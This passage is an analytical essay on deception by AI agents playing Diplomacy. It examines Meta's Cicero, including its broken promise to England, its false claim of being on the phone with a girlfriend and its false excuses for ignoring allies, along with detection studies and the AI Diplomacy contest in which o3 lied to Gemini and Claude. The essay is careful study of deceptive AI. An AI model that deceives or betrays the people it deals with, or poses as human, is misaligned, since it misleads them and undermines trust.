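This is a broken promise and a betrayal by any reasonable standard. It isn't clearly a lie, because nothing in the exchange shows that Cicero was insincere when it made the agreement. The explanation is harder to classify. It gives a good reason for attacking, and Cicero's planner did predict Russia's moves, so the planner may have rated a Russian attack as likely. But the language model never received the planner's reasons. It generated one itself, after training on many players' excuses for the same act. If the explanation was accurate, that was partly luck. Park and colleagues present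 it as Cicero explaining its deception, which assumes that Cicero had access to its own motives.

### An excuse for being away

In the fourth example, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan of the Cicero team had made the exchange public in 2022.

The statement was obviously false, and Park and colleagues call it a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. It may well have had that effect, but the statement is weak evidence of a strategy. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to generate made-up details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website, because people often mention these things in the training data and the model had no true information about them. The team blocked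 about a hundred words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet", but the remark about a girlfriend got past the filter.

Cicero had no information about where it had been, so it had no belief that the message could contradict. It wrote something a person might have written. The example involves no promise or alliance, but it illustrates a different problem. A system trained to write like a person, and entered in a league where everyone assumes it is one, will sometimes claim to have a person's life.

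### Meta's reply and the critics' answer

When the survey appeared in *Patterns*, Meta did not dispute that Cicero had deceived people. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), the company said that Cicero was "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products.

This reply is about how much the examples matter, and Meta had some support on that point. One commenter on Mowshowitz's essay compared Cicero to the computer opponents in the strategy game *Civilization*, which sometimes attack despite a peace treaty, and thought it hardly made sense to call this deception. The comparison works for Cicero's orders but not for its messages, because a *Civilization* opponent doesn't write to players in their own language to tell them their border is safe.

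Peter Park, the survey's first author, told AFP that people could reasonably dismiss such findings only if they expected AI systems to remain about as capable of deception as they are now. His argument is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the subject is unimportant, but it doesn't show that other systems would behave as Cicero did, since few of them combine a planner and a language model in this way.

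Park and colleagues also draw the broader lesson that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest. Cicero is a poor example of this, because its language model only imitated human messages, so training never rewarded it for misleading anyone. *We need to talk about Cicero* makes a similar mistake when it suggests that Cicero "gamed" a loosely written rule against backstabbing. Cicero never had the chance to learn a way around the rule. The gap was in the original design, which tied each message to Cicero's current plan but let the plan change afterwards.

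The same essay argues that Cicero's success is evidence of deception, because some deception helps in Diplomacy and a strong player will use roughly the best amount. This conclusion would follow only if Cicero had found its level of honesty by trial and error, but its designers chose that level.

### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, gave a more detailed account in *AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026. He agrees with his former colleagues that Cicero generally didn't lie about what it was doing, and he thinks this was good strategy. Each lie makes the victim less likely to believe the next message, so lies only work if a player uses them sparingly.

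When Cicero planned something that a player wouldn't like, it usually stopped writing to them. Zijlstra says it would generate honest messages about its plan, and the filter that checked whether a message was strategically wise would reject them all. If Cicero proposed a plan to an ally and the ally suggested another that was worse for Cicero, it sometimes went ahead with its own plan without replying.

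On the next turn Cicero often apologised, saying it hadn't seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it picked this up from the training data, where people say such things after a silence. He found the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The ally would forgive an honest mistake and carry on, and Cicero kept whatever it had gained.

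This excuse is more troubling than any of Park and colleagues' examples except the promise to England. It was false, or usually false, because Cicero took incoming messages into account when it recalculated its plan. It concerned the game, and it persuaded people to keep cooperating with a player who had just ignored them. If a human player did this regularly, it would be effective deception. But each part has an ordinary explanation: the planner chose its own orders, something kept Cicero from announcing them, and the language model produced the usual apology. Cicero's honesty method checked messages against planned orders, so it could not catch a false statement about why Cicero had been silent.

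Zijlstra's explanation of the silence doesn't quite match the published design. The filter for strategic value always left some candidate messages, so it couldn't have silenced Cicero by itself. A separate model, trained on people's habits, determined whether Cicero replied, and people often ignore a player they are about to attack. Some of the silence that looked calculated to Zijlstra may therefore have been Cicero imitating human players.

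Other observers describe Cicero differently. Goff told Vice that it did better even when it announced its attacks, because people then believed it when it said it wouldn't attack. Mowshowitz noted that human players tend to give themselves away by becoming curt with someone they are about to stab. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, he listed Cicero's ability to keep up detailed conversations with all six opponents throughout the game as one of its advantages. He was judging mostly from one recorded game. Zijlstra and Goff both saw far more of Cicero, though Zijlstra was recalling it almost four years later, and they may have had different versions in mind. None of the three gives figures.

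### Reading intent from a transcript

Park told Courthouse News that his team had found many examples of Cicero "systematically deceiving" people. Their survey describes only a few and doesn't count the promises Cicero kept, so readers can't tell whether Cicero misled people often or the researchers found the worst moments in 5,277 messages.

By a rough estimate, error alone would have led Cicero to send about 48 messages in the league that contradicted its plans, or slightly more than one per game. When the researchers tested their filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, about 762 passed, and 7 of those (about 0.9%) contradicted the plan. The estimate assumes the same rate in the league, though the final version may have done better. Many of these messages would have been harmless. But even if Cicero had never benefited from misleading anyone, a determined critic could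 probably have found several messages that looked like lies.

The transcripts and orders together show which promises Cicero broke. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) later compared the two and found Cicero less deceptive than people. The transcripts also show what opponents had been led to expect, which is most of the evidence needed to identify a betrayal. But they don't include the plan Cicero had when it sent each message, so readers can't tell a lie from a sincere promise that Cicero abandoned a minute later.

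Meta released Cicero's code and models, so a researcher could investigate further than with a human player by restoring the position and conversation from just before the promise to England and running the planner again. The planner chooses some of the options it considers at random, so one run wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred would show which plans were likely. If France helped Germany into the North Sea in nearly all of them, the promise was probably false when Cicero sent it. If France usually defended England, Lewis's explanation would be much more plausible. The researcher could then delete the promise from the conversation and run the planner again. If Cicero still planned to attack, England's trust made no difference to the decision. Otherwise, Cicero attacked because England believed the promise.

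## Tests of how much Cicero's talk contributed to its success

Cicero's average score in the online league was more than double its opponents', but that doesn't show whether it won through negotiation or through better orders. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes new games that a group led from the University of Maryland ran to find out. In some games, the researchers recorded what human players planned before negotiating, which of their own messages they meant as lies, and which incoming messages they disbelieved. In others, the researchers restricted what copies of Cicero could say to each other and measured how well the copies did.

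### Twenty-four games against people who knew

The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and Cicero played the other powers. In total, people played 69 powers and Cicero played 99. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns. The human players knew that a computer was playing, but not which powers it controlled.

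Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They then labelled every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. The games lasted more than 200 player-hours and produced 27,665 messages. Cicero wrote about 205 messages for each power it played, and people wrote about 107 each.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It had 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The average number of centres held at the end of a game is better evidence of its strength.

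| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better with every power, though only just with Italy. Some averages come from few games, since people played France 14 times but England only five. People were also outnumbered in most games. Copies of Cicero share a planner and a model of how others will behave, so they may have cooperated with each other unusually easily, as copies of DORA did.

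The paper says that Cicero beat top players, but it gives no ratings for the participants. At least half of the 25 people who answered a survey question about their ability agreed that they were really good at Diplomacy. Their skill matters because negotiation should make the most difference between players whose tactics are about equal. If the participants were much weaker tacticians than Cicero, it could have won whatever messages it sent.

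### From a sentence to a verdict

To compare messages with orders, the researchers needed a program that could recognise a promise. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. Annotators converted 8,878 pieces of text from earlier human games into this notation. About half of the texts mentioned no move, and only 598 contained full information, because players often leave out what the map makes obvious. Training a parser on these examples raised its score on a standard measure of agreement with human annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

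In the paper's main example, England tells Germany that it could steal St Petersburg from Russia if it were in Sweden, and offers support. Germany agrees. England hasn't said which units it means, but Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, next to Sweden, and England has one in Norway that can support it. Germany's agreement therefore becomes a specific order, fleet from Skagerrak to Sweden, and the program looks for that order among the ones Germany finally submits. If $a$ is the promised order, Germany has broken its promise when

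$$a \notin A_{\text{final}}$$

England has persuaded Germany if the suggested order is in Germany's final set but was not in its original plan:

$$a \in A_{\text{final}} \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin A_{\text{initial}}$$

| Fleet's planned move before the talks | Fleet's final move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | Germany kept its promise, and England persuaded it |
| Sweden | Sweden | Germany kept its promise, but England didn't persuade it |
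| North Sea | Norway, attacking England | Germany broke its promise |
| Sweden | Denmark, to guard against France, without telling England | Germany broke its promise |

A person's initial plan was the set of orders they had entered before negotiating, and Cicero's was the intent from its planner. The last row of the table shows a change of mind, which the program counts the same way as a planned attack.

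### Broken promises, lies and suspicions

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises found | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

The researchers conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. People broke promises about twice as often per message, but Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages per power as people did, so the totals over a whole game were almost equal. By the program's count, Cicero broke about 1.3 promises per power and people broke about 1.4 each.

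The program also made many mistakes. An expert who checked 4,792 messages found that only 20 of the 39 it had flagged were real cases, and that it had missed another eight. In one false alarm, Italy had agreed to a particular retreat if it lost Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia. If the parser misread people's messages more often than Cicero's, that could account for much of the difference in the table. The expert's own judgements give the researchers' conclusion some support, though. The expert found 16 cases in a sample of 1,611 messages from people (1.0%) and 28 among the 4,792 from people and Cicero together (0.6%).

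People labelled 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to each other. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people wrote, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. They labelled as lies about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. People therefore lied more readily to Cicero, though the relative gap is smaller than the paper's percentages suggest. The researchers think people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

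These lies hardly overlapped with the broken promises. In a sample of 1,611 messages, senders had labelled 75 as lies and the expert found 16 broken promises, but only three messages were in both groups. In one of the paper's examples, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true and then moved in. Lies often concerned relationships, such as a false offer to work together, which no single order contradicts. Nobody labelled Cicero's messages, so the study measures its broken promises but not its lies. Markus Zijlstra recalled in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero made the excuse that it hadn't seen a message in time. The study would also miss this, because the excuse promises nothing.

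People were bad at spotting deception. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of those from other people, but caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. They did not trust Cicero much, despite its low rate of broken promises. In 45% of responses to the survey after the games, people agreed that human players communicated transparently, and in 17% they said the same of the AI players.

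### Why Cicero persuaded people less often

People and Cicero both made suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages, but people were twice as likely as Cicero to change another person's orders. The program identified these cases more reliably than broken promises, and 81% of the ones it identified were real.

Cicero may be less convincing, but the low figure has at least two other possible causes. People who suspected they were talking to a program may have rejected suggestions they would have taken from a person. That wouldn't have happened in the league, where nobody knew about Cicero. Cicero also prefers to ask for orders that the recipient is already likely to give. If Germany was going to move to Sweden anyway, a suggestion to go there can't count as persuasion, even if it was useful for confirming the plan.

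Only 8.6% of people's suggestions changed Cicero's orders. This fits Cicero's design, since its planner follows a suggestion only when doing so looks beneficial to Cicero.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was much harsher about Cicero's messages in an interview for the University of Southern California (Lee 2024, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*). "It's garbage," he said, adding that Cicero repeats things players have said before and that its talk doesn't reflect what it is doing. The point about repetition is fair, since Cicero was trained to imitate human messages. But the claim that its talk doesn't reflect its actions is hard to reconcile with his own study, which found few broken promises, unless he meant that most of the messages had little to do with Cicero's orders.

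### Taking the messages away

The most direct test of Cicero's talk was a set of 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages while the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three could write freely. In another 60, the researchers blocked all messages except those about game actions. In the last 60, the three sent random messages from old human games, matched to the sender, recipient and year. These messages looked plausible but had nothing to do with the position on the board.

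The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the choice of power affected the final number of centres.

| Comparison | Estimated gain in centres | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about game actions instead of random ones | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Playing France instead of Russia | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |

Writing freely did no better than sending messages about game actions, and neither did significantly better than sending random messages. The University of Maryland's summary of the project attributes Cicero's wins to "superhuman strategy, not superhuman communication".

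These games support the second half of that claim better than the first. All seven copies had the same planner, and France's advantage comes from its starting position rather than tactical skill, so the experiment can't show how much the planner contributed. It also can't rule out a useful benefit from talking. The average power finishes with just under five centres, so a gain of 0.9 centres, the top of the interval, would be almost a fifth more.

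Talk may also matter less between copies of Cicero than between Cicero and people. Each copy can already predict the others' moves well, so messages add less. A person who gets no reply from a neighbour may assume the neighbour is hostile and attack. The researchers proposed testing this with five to ten further games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves. Without such games, it remains possible that Cicero had to talk to keep up with people who were talking, even if talking gave it no advantage over them.

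Diplodocus also shows that an agent can score well above an equal share by planning alone. Without messages, it scored about as well against people as Cicero did in the league, although the opponents and conditions were different, so the similar scores prove little about the effect of messages. Negotiation was even a disadvantage for some later language models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, for example, finished with far fewer centres with negotiation switched on.

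Cicero's planning may have been good enough to win even with mediocre messages, so its wins are weak evidence about how it chose or kept its allies. Allies may still have been useful to Cicero, since it could cooperate with them through support orders without sending messages.

### Cicero as an adviser

If Cicero's strength is in its orders, people should gain more from its orders than from its messages. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested this with PHOLUS, a version of Cicero that advises a person during a game. On each turn, the software randomly assigned each player to receive suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither. The study covered 12 games and 41 players, some experienced and others from university clubs who had never played.

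| | Suggested orders accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Players who received suggested orders gained slightly more centres per turn, and those who received both suggested orders and suggested messages gained the most. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results than average, as was having no advice. Players without advice gained about 0.05 fewer centres a turn. Novices who received advice did about as well as experienced players. Three or four players usually lose all their centres in a game, but in five games where novices had both kinds of advice, only one player did.

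These results fit the idea that Cicero's orders are more valuable than its messages, though adding messages to the orders also seemed to help. Messages may be most useful to a player who also knows the orders they are meant to support. The effects are small and come from only 12 games. The design may also understate the value of messages. Good orders can win a centre immediately, but a friendly message may take several turns to help, and by then the player could be in a different advice group.

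The acceptance rates understate how much players used the suggested messages, because many of the messages they wrote themselves were close to the suggestions. But players often made their own decisions about alliances. Gu and colleagues report that PHOLUS sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player hoped to ally with, and they warn that its advice is less useful to players willing to give something up for a mutual gain. One would expect such advice from Cicero's one-turn planner.

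In one game, Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. Russia asked about the attack, and PHOLUS suggested deflecting the question, partly by telling Russia "I thought you were lying". Italy's human player ignored this and asked Turkey, which had a unit nearby, to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed and Warsaw held, so negotiation did save a centre here, but the idea of asking Turkey came from the player rather than PHOLUS.

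### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Cicero's planner can also help people judge each other's offers. The parser in the earlier study could identify a broken promise only after everyone had revealed their orders, too late to help the victim. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to warn players beforehand by working out what would happen if they trusted an offer that turned out to be false.

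Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to give the orders $\hat a_i$ and promises to give $\hat a_j$ in return. Without the offer, $i$ would have given $a_i$. If the offer is a trick, $j$ will actually give $a_j$. Cicero's value network estimates the future score, $u_i$ or $u_j$, that each player can expect from a combination of orders. The method uses these estimates to calculate three numbers:

$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

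$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the listener gains by accepting if the promise is true. Switch is what the listener loses if the promise is false. Edge is how much the deceiver gains because the listener accepted.

In the earlier Belgium example, suppose France plans to move an army from Paris to guard Brest. England asks France to send it to Picardy instead and promises support in Belgium, but intends to take Brest. With invented scores, France can expect 24% if both sides do as agreed and 21% if it guards Brest while England gives the support anyway, so the bait is 3 points. If France accepts and England attacks, France's score falls from 24% to 14%, so the switch is 10 points. If England attacks, it can expect 22% if Brest is empty and 17% if France guards it, so the edge is 5 points.

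An honest offer could produce the same numbers, because France would be just as exposed. The numbers measure the temptation to deceive, not the sender's intention. The researchers therefore combined them with a numerical representation of the message's wording and trained a classifier on messages that human players had labelled as true or false. They tested the classifier on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies, and compared it with an earlier neural network and with the small language model Llama 3.1 8B.

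| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| The new classifier | 95% | 24% |
| Llama, asked whether the message was deceptive | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing the message with Cicero's predicted orders | 15% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network | 26% | 17% |

The classifier caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm, over Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian attack. Germany kept its word, although it could have gained by betraying Russia. Llama caught more lies when asked directly, but it flagged almost half of all the messages, which would make its warnings useless in a game. The comparison is weak evidence of how today's much stronger language models would do. It also doesn't show how much the three numbers contributed, because the researchers don't report results for the same classifier given only the messages' wording.

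The classifier did less well on a much larger collection of games from Meta. It flagged 1.4% of messages. Reviewers compared the flagged messages with the senders' orders and found that 73% were deceptive. When Llama compared messages with predicted orders, 28% of those it flagged were deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues haven't tested whether warnings would help people during a game.

The method can assess only offers that name particular orders. Of the 61 lies it missed in the first test, 41 contained no such offer. When the researchers manually corrected the parser's errors in the other 20, the share of lies caught rose only from 24% to 30%. The method would probably also have missed Cicero's promise to help England defend the North Sea, the most serious example in the dispute over its honesty, because the promise didn't ask England to do anything.

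## Public contests between general-purpose language models

In June 2025 the AI researcher Alex Duffy and the developer Tyler Marques launched AI Diplomacy, in which ordinary chatbots played the full game. Unlike Cicero, which Meta built for Diplomacy and trained on tens of thousands of human games, these chatbots had no special training for the game. Seven models at a time played the seven powers, and viewers could watch on the streaming site Twitch. Every, the publication behind the project, listed 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other developers. Duffy wanted to find out which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure, and to get people outside the AI field to care about the answer.

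### How a turn ran

The team first gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, recalls that games froze and that the models chose moves more or less at random, often breaking the rules. His collaborator Sam Paech then asked whether a person could play from such a description. Nobody could, so the team rewrote everything in plain text.

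From then on, each model read a short account of who controlled what, which territories were connected and which moves mattered at that moment. It then negotiated and submitted its orders. It also scored its opponents from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally) and kept a private diary of its goals and its reflections on past moves and negotiations. The software summarized this material for the models to read before they decided what to do next.

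The scores and diaries probably changed how the models played. These models had to keep a list of allies and had somewhere to write down a long-term plan, whereas Cicero had no such list and no plan that outlasted the turn. Because the software required them to sort their neighbours into friends and enemies, the sorting is poor evidence that they had worked out for themselves that they needed allies. Their choices of whom to trust, and for how long, are more informative. Duffy published one pair of diaries in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing France, and OpenAI's o3, playing Italy, were each plotting to betray the other.

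The published rules gave the models one aim, to be the first to own 18 centres, and did not forbid lying. A newsletter from Every (2025) describes cooperation and betrayal as equally valid strategies in the game. Neither the newsletter nor Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on the project, quotes what the instructions said about deception. The instructions are public along with the rest of the code, but people who know the contest only from such reports can't tell how far the models were acting on a hint to deceive. A lie would be stronger evidence that a model had worked out the advantage of lying for itself if the prompt told it simply to win than if the prompt said that good players deceive, in which case the lie would mainly show that the model can follow advice.

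### o3 against Gemini 2.5 Pro

In one game of the contest, o3 played Italy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. According to the newsletter, o3 told Germany that they were allies while secretly arranging its downfall, and it kept telling different players different lies for more than 40 game years. Firstpost reports that o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse".

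The newsletter also describes a "stop Germany coalition", which o3 led when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed close to winning. o3 secretly kept Germany from being eliminated, then turned at the last moment and won the game itself. Firstpost describes another case, in which o3 persuaded one of Anthropic's Claude models to leave its alliance with Gemini 2.5 Pro and work towards a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

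| Episode | What o3 told other players | What o3 wrote in its diary | What o3 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alliance with Germany | They were allies | It had misled Germany on purpose and was ready to "exploit German collapse" | Worked to bring Germany down |
| Coalition against Germany | They should stop Germany together | Not reported | Kept Germany alive, then took the win |
| Offer to Claude | They could reach a four-way draw | Not reported | Eliminated Claude, then won |

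Neither Every's newsletter nor Firstpost gives the year of any of these events, the text of o3's messages or any orders. The events may come from fewer than three games, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is o3's main rival in all of them and plays Germany in at least two.

The diary entry is still better evidence of a lie than anything in the dispute over Cicero, where nobody had a record of the plan behind the promise to England. But o3 wrote that it *had* misled Germany, so that part of the entry describes a past event. The diary was partly for reflecting on past negotiations, and a model may make a sincere promise, drop it, and later describe it as a clever deception. An entry stating the plan to deceive, written before the friendly message, would rule this out. The remark about exploiting a collapse is about future moves, and it could have influenced o3's later orders because the models read summaries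 based on their diaries. The newsletter doesn't mention any test of whether o3 would have attacked without that remark.

Forty game years is a long time to deceive another player in Diplomacy. It covers more than 80 rounds of movement orders, all of which Germany could inspect afterwards, whereas Cicero's league games stopped after eight years. Either o3 did Germany little visible harm for most of that time, or Gemini was bad at comparing promises with orders. If o3 mostly kept its word until it could gain a lot by breaking it, it behaved rather like the DeepMind agent that learned to save its betrayals for late in the game. The figure is uncertain, because Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play a strategy game* gives it as more than 40 turns, which would be about half as long.

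The coalition makes strategic sense. Suppose Germany has 15 centres, Italy 9, England 6 and France 4. Italy needs help to keep Germany from taking the three more it needs to win. But if the coalition destroys Germany, England and France are well placed to take many of its centres, and one of them could become the new leader. Italy would prefer Germany to survive, too weak to win but strong enough to keep the other two busy. A planner might well reach this conclusion, but it is also familiar advice about the balance of power, which o3 could have picked up from human writing about Diplomacy or European history.

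Every interpreted o3's play as "secretly protecting" Germany, but this also depends on the orders. The description is fair if Italy gave support orders to German units while urging others to attack them. If Italy merely attacked slowly because it was worried about France, that would also have helped Germany survive, without any double-dealing.

### The draw that the rules did not offer

Draws are common in ordinary Diplomacy, but Every's published rules for its contest mention only a win for the first power to reach 18 centres. So o3 apparently won Claude over with the prospect of a draw that could not happen.

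If o3 knew that the contest did not allow draws, it lied about the rules as well as its own intentions. But it may not have known. A model that has read a lot about Diplomacy will have come across many four-way draws, and might propose one without checking whether the contest allowed it. Claude could have accepted for the same reason. The imitation account explains this part of the episode quite well, because both models would have been following human custom. o3 then broke with its partners, which fits the planning account better, because with no draw available it had to do so at some point to win. But human players also break such deals, so this is only modest evidence of planning.

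In its launch announcement, Every wrote that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing. Firstpost doesn't specify which Claude model left Gemini for o3's side, but it was apparently Opus 4. If so, Every's description is too generous. Claude may have switched sides in the hope of a peaceful ending, and it may have warned Gemini first, but it still betrayed an ally that had reason to count on it.

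### Threats, long letters and personalities

DeepSeek's R1 opened one game by writing "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy took this to mean that an AI had decided, unprompted, that aggression was its best course. The message is weak evidence of this, because orders are secret and a player who intends to attack a fleet usually gains by keeping quiet. A threat can be worthwhile if it frightens the other side into retreating or tying up units in defence, but nothing in the reports suggests that R1 had considered this.

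According to the newsletter, R1 also tended to change its personality depending on which country it played. The imitation account would predict this if R1 was responding to the names, with one manner for Russia and another for England. But the countries have different neighbours and weaknesses, so a pure planner would change its behaviour too. Renaming the countries would test which explanation is right.

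Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early, which Every attributes to overthinking. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick impressed Duffy with how well it found allies and planned betrayals.

Xataka On called the contest a technological Rorschach test that revealed both the models' training biases and what viewers projected onto them. This seems right, at least for the labels given to the models. Viewers already thought of Claude as gentle and o3 as calculating, and a few vivid scenes were enough to confirm those impressions. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a paper on strategic lying by language models, mentions AI Diplomacy among earlier work on deception but says the contest was not a study, and presents the verdict on o3 as the organisers' opinion.

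### Who won

o3 was the clear winner. According to Firstpost, which mistakenly calls it "ChatGPT 3.0", it dominated a series of 15 games. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won a game, and R1 came close more than once. Every's newsletter instead mentions dozens of games, some of them lasting 36 hours. The larger number may include trial runs.

Luck is unlikely to explain such a large lead. If o3 played all 15 games and won eight, for example, a player of average strength would have roughly a one in 2,300 chance of doing as well. The results are much weaker evidence about the other models. Fifteen games have 105 places, so 18 models sharing them equally would get fewer than six games each. An average player would win none of six games about 40% of the time. A model that never won may therefore have been no worse than most of the others, and its play in two or three memorable games may not be typical of it.

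Results also depend on the opponents. False alliances help a player only if someone believes in them, and in at least one of o3's games a Claude model did. Six suspicious opponents might have united against o3 after receiving the same messages. The contest had no fixed set of opponents, so one model could face easier opponents than another.

Every's summary of the result was that the models that did best had learned to lie and betray. Nobody trained the models between games, so they didn't learn this from playing in the way that DORA learned from self-play. The summary also suggests that deceit made them successful, which the results can't show. o3 may have won mainly because it wrote better orders, and Duffy and colleagues later found that its lead over another model, Kimi K2, was larger when nobody could send messages.

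### How much the prompt matters

Two months after the launch, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) reported that a prompt telling GPT-5 to be more aggressive turned it "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Watching the model play under only one prompt would therefore have given a misleading impression of how it plays in general.

The article adds that Claude Sonnet 4 was a strong, fast player even without special prompting. In June the newsletter had said that the Claude models couldn't stop collaborating, even when they needed deception to survive. Both claims may be true, since a model can play well without deceiving anyone, but then deception would be less essential to success than the June headlines implied. The models, prompts and opponents may also have changed between the two reports.

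Every then offered $1,000 in prizes for a "Battle of the Bots" in September 2025, in which people competed to write the best prompts for their agents. Such a contest is a sensible way to measure how well a model can play with human coaching. It is less useful for judging how the model would play by itself, because each winning strategy comes partly from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Later rankings

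CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a page from a company that builds test environments for AI models, ranks 15 models on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 60% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 58% | o3, Grok 4 Fast |
| 57% | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 54% | GPT-5 Minimal |
| 53% | GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 |
| 49% | Hermes 4 405B |
| 45% | o4-mini |
| 41% | GPT-OSS-120B |
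| 38% | Llama 4 Maverick |
| 33% | GPT-5 Nano |
| 31% | AFM-4.5B |

The page doesn't give the number of games, the models' opponents or the meaning of the score. The scores average 49.5%, and the lowest is 31%. If these models played seven at a time against each other, the score can't be the share of games won, because that would average about 14%. An average near 50% would make sense if the score were the share of opponents that a model finished ahead of, but this is a guess.

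The top nine models are within seven percentage points of each other, and gaps that small probably mean very little. If each score came from 100 independent results, the margin of error near 60% would be about 10 points either way. CodeSOTA also lists the best public result for each model, which favours models with several attempts. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more likely to be real, since the smallest models are near the bottom, as one would expect.

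With those reservations, the ranking matches the result of Every's contest for o3 but not for Llama 4 Maverick, which comes thirteenth. Claude Opus 4.5 is one point behind o3, so if Claude Opus 4 really was too peaceful to win, its successor seems either not to have that problem or to have had a prompt that helped. The list doesn't show how often any of the models lied, and it is out of date, because its newest models are from late 2025.

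A chart from September 2026 supposedly plots models' skill at Diplomacy against how much they lied and betrayed. According to a post about it, Claude models lied the most, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest player and didn't need to lie. This would reverse the June 2025 account, in which OpenAI's model won by deceit and Claude was the pacifist. But the post is known only from an aggregator's copy, and the original chart, the number of games and the definition of a lie are all missing.

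The definition alone could reverse the order. Suppose one model makes 20 promises in a game and breaks four, while another makes five and breaks two. The first breaks twice as many promises, but the second breaks a larger share of its promises, 40% compared with 20%. The chart may also have counted every broken promise as a lie. Even with a good definition, a chart of this kind couldn't establish that GPT-6 Astra didn't need to lie, because a strong model that seldom lied might have done better still by lying more. Testing this would require running the same model in the same positions, with and without permission to deceive.

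## Controlled experiments with language models playing Diplomacy

In the public contest, the opponents changed from game to game and each game happened only once. Researchers can compare two models fairly only if both face the same opponents. To find out why a model broke a promise, they need to replay the same turn with one thing changed and see whether the model breaks the promise again. The harness that Duffy and colleagues described in 2025 allows both. Other researchers have changed the rules of the game or the design of the agent.

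### What a model reads before it moves

For each of the model's units, the harness lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres that the model doesn't own. The model also reads the recent orders and the year the game will end.

In each negotiation round, all the models send messages at the same time. Each model then writes a private summary for its own later use. It has to state its plans for the turn, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. It also rates every other power as an enemy (−2), unfriendly (−1), neutral (0), friendly (1) or an ally (2). Then it gives its orders. If it writes an invalid order or takes longer than 30 seconds, the software tries again, and if that keeps failing, it makes the unit hold.

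The statements of intent could help separate lies from changes of mind and mistakes, but Duffy and colleagues don't report any results for them.

The standard instructions encourage attack by telling each model to achieve world domination by controlling 18 centres, to expand aggressively and to avoid passive holds. None of the paper's basic prompts recommends lying, although having to say whether it will keep its agreements may give a model the idea. The harness also makes it easier for a model to support its own units than an ally's. It lists the ways in which the model's own units can support each other, but the model must work out how to support another power's unit.

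### France against six weaker opponents

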